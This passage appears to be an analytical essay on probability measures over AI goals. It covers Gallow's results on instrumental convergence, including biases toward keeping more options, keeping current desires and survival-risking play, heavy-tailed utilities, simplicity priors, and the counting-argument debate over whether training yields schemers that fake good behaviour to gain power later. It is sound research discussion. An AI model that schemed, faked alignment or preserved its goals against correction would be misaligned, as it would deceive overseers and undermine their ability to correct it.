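- Every outcome has the same expected utility, μ.
- The utility of each outcome is as likely to be at least x above μ as at least x below it.
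- The utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning some of them tells us nothing about the others.

These conditions imply that reversal leaves the measure over goals unchanged. After we subtract μ from every utility, flipping all the signs preserves each utility's distribution and keeps the utilities independent. The measure doesn't have to be symmetric across outcomes, so one outcome's utility could vary ten times as widely as another's.

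By Gallow's Proposition 3, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A, whatever their consequences. This follows from reversal symmetry because an act amounts to a lottery over outcomes, although Gallow proves it differently.

Several commenters on the draft object to the independence condition because they expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. One suggests correlated normal utilities instead. Proposition 3 still holds if the utilities are jointly normal with the same mean for every outcome, because reversal then leaves the measure over goals unchanged, however strong the correlations are. It fails only under lopsided measures, such as those under which most agents are hard to please.

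### Complete plans and first steps

Gallow applies the result to longer decisions by treating a complete plan as a single act. This works if Sia commits to a plan at the start and sticks to it. But even odds between any two plans don't imply even odds between first steps.

In one of Gallow's examples, Sia will end up with one of ten prizes. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Compared with any one other plan, taking the first prize is equally likely to be better or worse for her, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. Under any measure that treats the prizes symmetrically and gives ties probability zero, she therefore waits on the first day with probability 90%. Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

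Gallow finds another bias towards Sia keeping her current desires. Suppose Sia will choose between a and b, and changing her desires would make her choose a. There are three possible results: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, or a with new ones. She changes her desires only if she likes the last result best. Gallow shows that the probability that she keeps them is above 50%, and it is 2/3 under any symmetric measure without ties.

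An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her plans begin with playing, so other things being equal, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

One commenter argues that Proposition 3 doesn't settle whether the best plan is likely to begin with a step such as improving technology, which is the question behind instrumental convergence. The best plan could almost always begin that way, even if the odds are even between any two plans. Gallow had already told this commenter about two competing biases. More plans may begin with a step that gives Sia power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He didn't know which bias was stronger.

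### Acts that leave less to chance

The bias against chance comes from Gallow's Proposition 4, which makes the stronger assumption that all utilities are independent and have the same normal distribution. Sia's goal then follows the uniform measure on the sphere.

He also assumes that Sia faces what he calls grand-world decisions, in which no outcome can result from two different acts, because a full description of an outcome includes what she did. If Sia could have A for sure, B for sure, or an even chance of the same two outcomes, no goal would make the gamble better than both. But in a grand-world decision the gamble has its own outcomes, so she might prefer it to both, for instance because she likes not knowing what will happen.

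If an act gives its outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard deviation of its expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + ...).

This number is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The less an act leaves to chance, the larger the number is. By Proposition 4, the probability that an act is best increases with this number if everything else stays the same.

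The proposition needs at least three acts, since Proposition 3 gives even odds between two. Gallow's proof also does not account for the fact that a larger spread makes an act more likely to beat its rivals when its expected utility is above μ, but less likely when it is below. With two or more rivals, the gains outweigh the losses. Suppose an act at some distance above μ beats each of two similar rivals with probability q. It beats both with probability q², and at the same distance below μ it beats both with probability (1 − q)². The sum q² + (1 − q)² is smallest when q is 1/2 and grows as the distance from μ increases, so a larger spread raises the act's overall chance of beating both.

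For example, suppose Sia chooses between two sure outcomes and a lottery over four other outcomes with equal probabilities. The lottery is best with probability

1/4 + arcsin(1/5)/(2π),

or 28.2%, and each sure outcome is best with probability 35.9%. The lottery is also worst only 28.2% of the time, because averaging four utilities usually gives a value close to the middle. As the number of equally likely outcomes in the lottery grows, its chance of being best falls towards 25%. By Gallow's Proposition 5, 25% is also the lowest possible probability for any of three acts in a grand-world decision under his three original conditions.

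Independence matters much more here than it did for Proposition 3. If the utilities of the lottery's four outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the lottery is best with probability 31.3%. With a correlation of 0.9, the probability is 33.0% and the bias almost disappears, because Sia values the four outcomes almost equally and it matters little to her which one she gets.

Suppose one first step leads to ten plans and another leads to a single sure outcome. If each of the ten plans has its own certain outcome, Sia takes the first step with ten plans with probability 10/11, or 90.9%. If each plan instead leads to four equally likely outcomes of its own, the probability falls to 77.0% under the uniform measure on the sphere. In this example, the bias toward having more plans is stronger than the bias against leaving more to chance.

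Gallow doubts that the bias against chance supports the usual predictions about superintelligent agents. Nick Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement among things that would help with almost any goal, but enhancement might leave more to chance, since Sia can't know what she will choose afterwards. An act can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, when people pick a number up to a billion, they favour round ones, but hardly anyone picks exactly 500 million.

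### What heavier tails do

Distributions with heavier tails than the normal distribution produce extreme utilities more often, but Gallow doesn't consider them. We can derive their effect using stable distributions. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that a weighted sum of independent draws from a stable distribution follows the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Each stable distribution has an index α between 0 and 2, and a lower α means heavier tails. The normal distribution has α = 2, and the Cauchy distribution, whose mean doesn't exist, has α = 1.

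If X follows a symmetric stable distribution with scale 1, the average value of cos(tX) is exp(−|t|^α) for every t. Multiplying X by a probability p changes this to exp(−p^α|t|^α). For a sum of independent symmetric terms, these averages multiply, so the exponents add up. The expected utility of a lottery therefore has the same distribution as the utility of a single outcome multiplied by

(p₁^α + p₂^α + ...)^(1/α).

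For α = 2, this is Gallow's formula. The table compares a sure outcome, which always has spread 1, with a lottery over four equally likely outcomes. The last column again gives the chance that the lottery is better than both of two sure outcomes, when all six outcomes are different.

| Index α | Spread of the four-way lottery | Chance that the lottery is best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% |
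| 1/2 | 4 | Above 33.3% |
| Approaching 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 41.7% |

At α = 1, the average of four utilities has the same distribution as a single utility, so leaving more to chance makes no difference, and when α is below 1 the bias reverses.

The limit is 41.7% because, when the tails are extremely heavy, one outcome matters far more to the agent than all the others, and it is equally likely to be very good or very bad. Four of the six outcomes belong to the lottery, so the most important one is in the lottery with probability 2/3. The lottery is best if that outcome is very good, which contributes 1/3. If the most important outcome is instead a sure outcome and is very bad, the lottery has a 1/2 chance of beating the other sure outcome. This adds 1/12, for a total of 5/12.

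The same mathematics appears in finance, where the weights are portfolio shares instead of probabilities. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, cite Eugene Fama's 1965 work as an early finding that diversification can backfire when risks have infinite means. According to Chen and Wang, dividing money among independent stable assets makes the total less spread out if the mean is finite and more spread out if it is infinite. They add that the finite-mean result also holds for symmetric distributions whose density has a concave logarithm. These include the uniform distribution, so in this example an act that leaves more to chance is also at a disadvantage under the uniform measure after range normalization.

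The bias can reverse even under Gallow's conditions. These require every utility to have a finite mean, which excludes the heavy-tailed cases in which the bias vanishes or reverses, but we can make the mean finite by cutting off the tails. Suppose we draw utilities from the symmetric stable distribution with α = 1/2 and replace any draw beyond some enormous limit with a new one. The resulting utilities meet all three conditions. If the limit is high enough, replacements are so rare that the four-way lottery is still best more than a third of the time. The standard deviation of its expected utility is now half that of a sure outcome, as in the normal case, but the bias is in the opposite direction. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) cites a similar result for portfolios, by Rustam Ibragimov and Johan Walden, in which diversification still makes losses more spread out if the tails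 are cut off at a high enough limit.

If we also drop reversal symmetry, lighter tails can reverse the bias. The table below uses the same choice between a four-way lottery and two sure outcomes.

| Distribution of each utility | Chance that the lottery is best | Chance for each sure outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 27.1% | 36.5% |
| Normal | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Cauchy | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Exponential | 37.8% | 31.1% |
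| Mirrored exponential | 19.8% | 40.1% |

Agents with exponential utilities strongly like only a few outcomes, and a lottery over four outcomes has four chances to include one of them. If the utilities are mirrored, the lottery instead has four chances to include an outcome the agent strongly dislikes. The 19.8% is below Gallow's minimum of 25%, which is possible because the mirrored exponential distribution isn't symmetric about its mean.

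One-sided heavy tails have an even stronger effect. Under the Lévy distribution, a stable distribution with α = 1/2 and only positive values, the expected utility of the four-way lottery has the same distribution as four times the utility of one sure outcome. An agent choosing between the lottery and the sure outcome prefers the lottery with probability 70.5%, so the even odds of Proposition 3 no longer hold either.

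### Is Gallow's measure the natural one?

In the discussion of the draft, Gallow accepts that objections should target how he assigns probabilities to desires. He calls his method "the most natural way of distributing probabilities I could come up with" and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. He says he was trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis by interpreting it in light of the orthogonality thesis, the view that an intelligent agent could have any desires. He reasons that if intelligence doesn't favour some desires over others, we shouldn't either when we assign probabilities.

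This is a reasonable defence of giving every outcome the same expected utility. It is a less convincing defence of the condition that utilities are symmetric about μ. Together with independence, that condition guarantees even odds between any two acts before we know anything about them. Tarsney's conditions for a random goal don't include symmetry under reversal, because he avoids assumptions that ignorance doesn't clearly justify. Someone who knows nothing about Sia may have no reason to expect hard-to-please goals more than easy-to-please ones, but treating them as equally likely is another use of the principle of indifference.

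The defence doesn't extend to the normal distribution in Proposition 4. Gallow introduces it as a stronger assumption to help think the matter through and gives no separate argument for it. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to prefer the normal distribution to the stable distribution with its tails cut off, which meets the same three conditions and makes Sia more likely to choose the act that leaves more to chance.

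## What besides symmetry could decide which measure to use?

Gallow asked his critics which distribution over desires they would use instead of his. One candidate makes simple goals more probable than complicated ones.

### Random programs

Arbital's *Random utility function* describes drawing a computer program at random, where the program takes a description of an outcome and returns its utility. The complexity of a utility function u, written K(u), is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and the probability of u is proportional to 2^(−K(u)). Each extra bit halves the probability, so a function with a complexity of 20 bits is 1,024 times as probable as one with a complexity of 30 bits.

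To get a measure over goals, we add up the probabilities of all the utility functions that express the same goal, such as u and 2u + 5. This doesn't require a normalization.

We produced the uniform measure after range normalization by drawing each outcome's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Arbital explicitly rejects this method because nobody could optimize the resulting function. If the utilities of different outcomes are unrelated, the only way to find a good outcome is to check them one at a time. Arbital's version of the orthogonality thesis covers only goals that an agent could tractably pursue.

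The same objection applies to the uniform measure on the sphere. Programs are finite strings, so we can put them all in one infinite list. The measure gives probability 0 to each goal that a program on the list specifies, so a goal drawn from the measure almost certainly has no program.

Accepting a rough description doesn't help much. Suppose we accept any program whose goal has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the random goal. With a million outcomes, the probability that a random goal correlates this strongly with a given goal is about 2^(−207,500). There are fewer than 2^200,001 programs of up to 200,000 bits (25 kilobytes), so the probability that any of them is accepted is below 2^(−7,000).

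Weighting goals by simplicity gives up symmetry between outcomes. If we number a million outcomes and let each one's utility equal its number, a very short program can compute the utilities. If we then shuffle the utilities, the program typically has to contain the permutation, which takes about 18.5 million bits. So the results that depend on relabelling no longer follow, including the 1/k chance that a given outcome is the favourite. Simple goals also tend to give many outcomes the same utility.

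Tarsney's Propositions 1 and 2 don't use symmetry, and they still hold under a measure that gives more probability to goals with shorter programs. Every open region of the sphere contains goals whose utilities are rational numbers. These goals have programs, so every open region has positive probability. But we have to exclude total indifference explicitly, because a constant function has one of the shortest programs.

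If each extra bit in a goal's program halves the goal's probability, Gallow's even odds between any two lotteries hold only in a weaker form. Adding an instruction to flip the sign turns a program for u into a program for −u. If that instruction takes at most three bits, a goal is at most eight times as probable as its opposite. The chance that a random agent prefers one lottery to another is then between 1/9 and 8/9, provided that no agent is indifferent between them.

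### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if we supply an interpreter, so switching languages changes K(u) by at most the length of an interpreter. Computer scientists often ignore this constant, but Joe Carlsmith isn't sure when it is safe to do so. He discusses the problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023), his report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training.

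Ignoring the choice of language isn't safe when we want probabilities. Suppose we start with any language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight of all goals at or below 1. We put seven zeros in front of every program and add a one-bit program, "1", for a goal of our choice. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but the chosen goal has weight 1/2 and all the others together have at most 1/128. After we scale the weights to add up to 1, the chosen goal has a probability of at least 64/65, or about 98.5%.

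The choice of language thus affects the probabilities, as the choice of normalization did, but it can change them much more. For three outcomes, switching from range to variance normalization changed the chance that m exceeds 0.9 from 10% to 8.7%. Switching languages can make almost any describable goal nearly certain.

Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures of it all track the same thing. Someone who holds this view might dismiss the seven-zeros language as a trick and say that sensible languages roughly agree. Carlsmith grants that different measures often give similar results, but he doesn't want to assume the view. Even a realist would still have to decide how to adjust the measure. Arbital suggests adjusting it to deal with programs that never finish, to keep extremely simple programs from getting almost all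 the probability, and to require that the goal be feasible to optimize. Each adjustment can be made in many ways.

It is also unclear why the utility function, rather than the agent, should be simple. In an online exchange with Turner, a critic points out that claims about "most" utility functions depend heavily on how we quantify over them, and gives the example of an agent that acts partly at random. Such an agent is easy to program, but a utility function under which exactly those actions are optimal would be extremely complicated, because under any simple one a different action would eventually be optimal. A measure that favours simple agents can therefore favour complicated utility functions.

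Turner replies that reward functions have more structure than utility functions over whole histories of the universe. Rewards typically add up over time and depend on what the agent observes, so an agent can earn them repeatedly by the same means. Turner expects most reward functions to produce strong convergent instrumental goals, but agrees that uniformly sampled utility functions over whole histories might not.

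### The process that produces the agent

Arbital also says that a random utility function is not the utility function of a randomly chosen existing agent. One commenter on Gallow's draft takes the opposite view, and thinks that talk of "most goals" is highly arbitrary at best and that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one induced by the training procedure we actually use to create AI systems.

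A training run usually starts from random numbers and works through its data in a partly random order. If we could repeat the run many times and identify the goal of each trained system, the frequencies of those goals would approach a measure on the sphere. As with random programs, we wouldn't need a normalization. We also wouldn't expect the measure to be symmetric, since developers reward some outcomes and penalize others.

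Tarsney also thinks that detailed predictions require facts about where utility functions come from. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off, but that probability is sensitive to the measure.

We don't know this measure, and it depends on which training runs we count as repetitions. We could vary only the random starting point, or also the data, the design of the network and the company that trains it. A trained system has a place on the sphere only if it has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

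Still, asking about the process can correct bad guesses. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's chords to argue that "random" has no meaning until we know how the sampling works. When we reason about shares of a space of goals, we replace a complicated system with a simplified picture that can distort sizes, just as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

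In the comments, the essay's author supposes that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet many intelligent animals evolved legs. We can't tell how likely a feature is from how rare it is among the possibilities, because selection may strongly favour it.

### Refusing to pick one measure

A reader of that essay objects that we don't need to know the right measure, because in almost all ways of describing the space of possible minds, goals that are friendly to humans take up a tiny share unless we build in very specific information. The author replies that this is "just a counting argument about counting arguments". To say that almost all measures agree, we need a way to weight the measures, and we would again have to decide which weighting to use.

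A more careful approach is to specify a class of measures and claim only what holds for all of them. Tarsney, for example, requires a result to hold for every symmetric, regular measure that excludes total indifference. The table applies this method to the earlier choice between C for certain and an even chance of A or B, assuming that no agent is indifferent between the two options and that ties between outcomes have probability 0.

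| Class of measures | Chance that the agent takes C |
|---|---|
| Symmetric and unchanged by reversal | Exactly 1/2 |
| Symmetric | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| No goal more than eight times as probable as its opposite | Between 1/9 and 8/9 |
| All measures | Between 0 and 1 |

On this approach, we have to defend a class of measures rather than a single measure. Tarsney's class excludes measures that favour simple goals, because they aren't symmetric. If we add them, Propositions 1 and 2 still hold for the whole class, but his results about relabelled positions don't.

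The reader also doubts that anyone can do without a single probability. Suppose the result of building superintelligent AI didn't affect us, and someone offered us a billion dollars if the AI spares humanity in return for one cent if it doesn't. The reader argues that anyone who accepts has an implied probability. But accepting only shows that we put the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. If every measure in our class puts that chance between 1% and 99%, all of them recommend the bet. They disagree about bets at even odds, and the essay's author does report being reluctant to bet near 50%.

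### The counting argument for scheming

The choice of measure matters in a dispute about how advanced AI systems will turn out. *Scheming AIs* defines a schemer as a system that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a system has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and expect that earning reward now will help. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that have this understanding and are trained with methods like those of 2023.

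One of his reasons is a counting argument. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. It has to want coins, something closely correlated with coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins for now. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well, and training will probably produce one.

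The version Carlsmith calls strict treats all individual systems with a high reward as equally likely. He doubts this step and compares it to guessing where Bob ate. If Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we don't know which food he prefers, we may be inclined to give each cuisine the same probability instead of each restaurant. This choice can change the result greatly. Carlsmith's report sorts systems into four classes, so equal probability for each class would give schemers 25%, though his own 25% estimate doesn't come from this calculation. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, equal probability for each goal would make scheming practically certain.

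Even that ratio might not matter much. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. If each step can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset a factor of 2^100, and a large training run has far more.

Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite and needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'", although a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings. He relies more on a version of the counting argument that he calls hazy, though he admits it is unprincipled. He thinks the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with one, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all.

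### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope respond with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs. By this argument, there are "more" memorizing networks, so we should expect training to produce one.

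Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. If we pick a function uniformly from all those that get the 992 problems right, its chance of solving any given new problem is 1 in 19,999. Yet real networks do learn to add, even though they can also represent bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data.

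The parody, in which all functions are equally likely, has the same structure as drawing utilities independently. Knowing the answers to 992 problems, or the utilities of 992 outcomes, doesn't help us predict the next one. Learning is therefore impossible under the first assumption, and under the second, an agent that wants chocolate in a red cup is no more likely than any other to want it in a blue one.

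Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They say that fair dice obey it only because people design them to, and that applying it to a die's orientation in space would lead us to expect dice to come to rest on their corners. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to variables that explain the others. This version would support counting goals if goals explained behaviour, but they think training shapes behaviour directly and a goal is only a way of summarizing the result. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

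### Counting programs instead

The main reply, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others in the comments on the essay, is that the parody should instead count programs or parameter settings, because many of them can compute the same function. Suppose we count all 1,000-bit programs in a language that ignores whatever comes after an end marker. If a function needs only 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so at least 2^900 of these programs compute it. A function that needs 900 bits leaves only 100 bits free.

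Counting programs therefore amounts to weighting functions by simplicity, much as Arbital weights utility functions. Counting this way no longer implies that networks will memorize, since addition is simpler than a table of arbitrary answers. This reply answers the objection to counting arguments in general, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect schemers. Another commenter asks what counting still adds once simplicity supplies the weights.

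Its defenders answer that this weighting also favors schemers, because a program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies a helpful goal. Carlsmith tries to estimate this advantage and concludes that it is probably very small. A system that can represent 2^50 concepts needs about 50 bits to point to a typical one, so even the simplest possible goal saves only about 50 parameters, if each holds one bit. That is one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters.

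Under Arbital's measure, however, a saving of 50 bits makes a goal about 10^15 times as probable. The same difference in simplicity can be negligible or overwhelming, depending on how strongly training favours short descriptions, and we have to study training to find out. Similarly, Carlsmith argues in his reply to Belrose and Pope that the fact that networks generalize doesn't tell us whether training disfavours schemers. If Bob chose golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he doesn't pick activities at random, but not which food he likes. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about whether training disfavours schemers could quickly outweigh any count.

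None of these arguments relies on a measure derived from affine invariance. Carlsmith loosely counts systems or goals, Hubinger counts programs, and Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether.

### Evidence from training

A 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, provides some evidence about which goals training favours. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin to a random position in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would have fitted those episodes just as well, so the result suggests that training favours simple goals, though not always the intended one.

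This agent was far too limited to scheme. Another commenter argues that once a system can scheme, almost every goal fits the training data, because almost every goal gives it a reason to earn reward. Further training episodes then can't distinguish between the goals, so their relative probabilities depend entirely on whatever else training favours.

Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the point that if all schemer goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the reward doesn't keep a system's goal fixed, so the goal could drift from one schemer goal to another. A system that expected this would have less reason to scheme, since it might have a different goal by the time it gained power.

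The disagreement has continued since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if developers keep using current training methods, they will produce AI systems with preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and don't offer a theory that data could refute.
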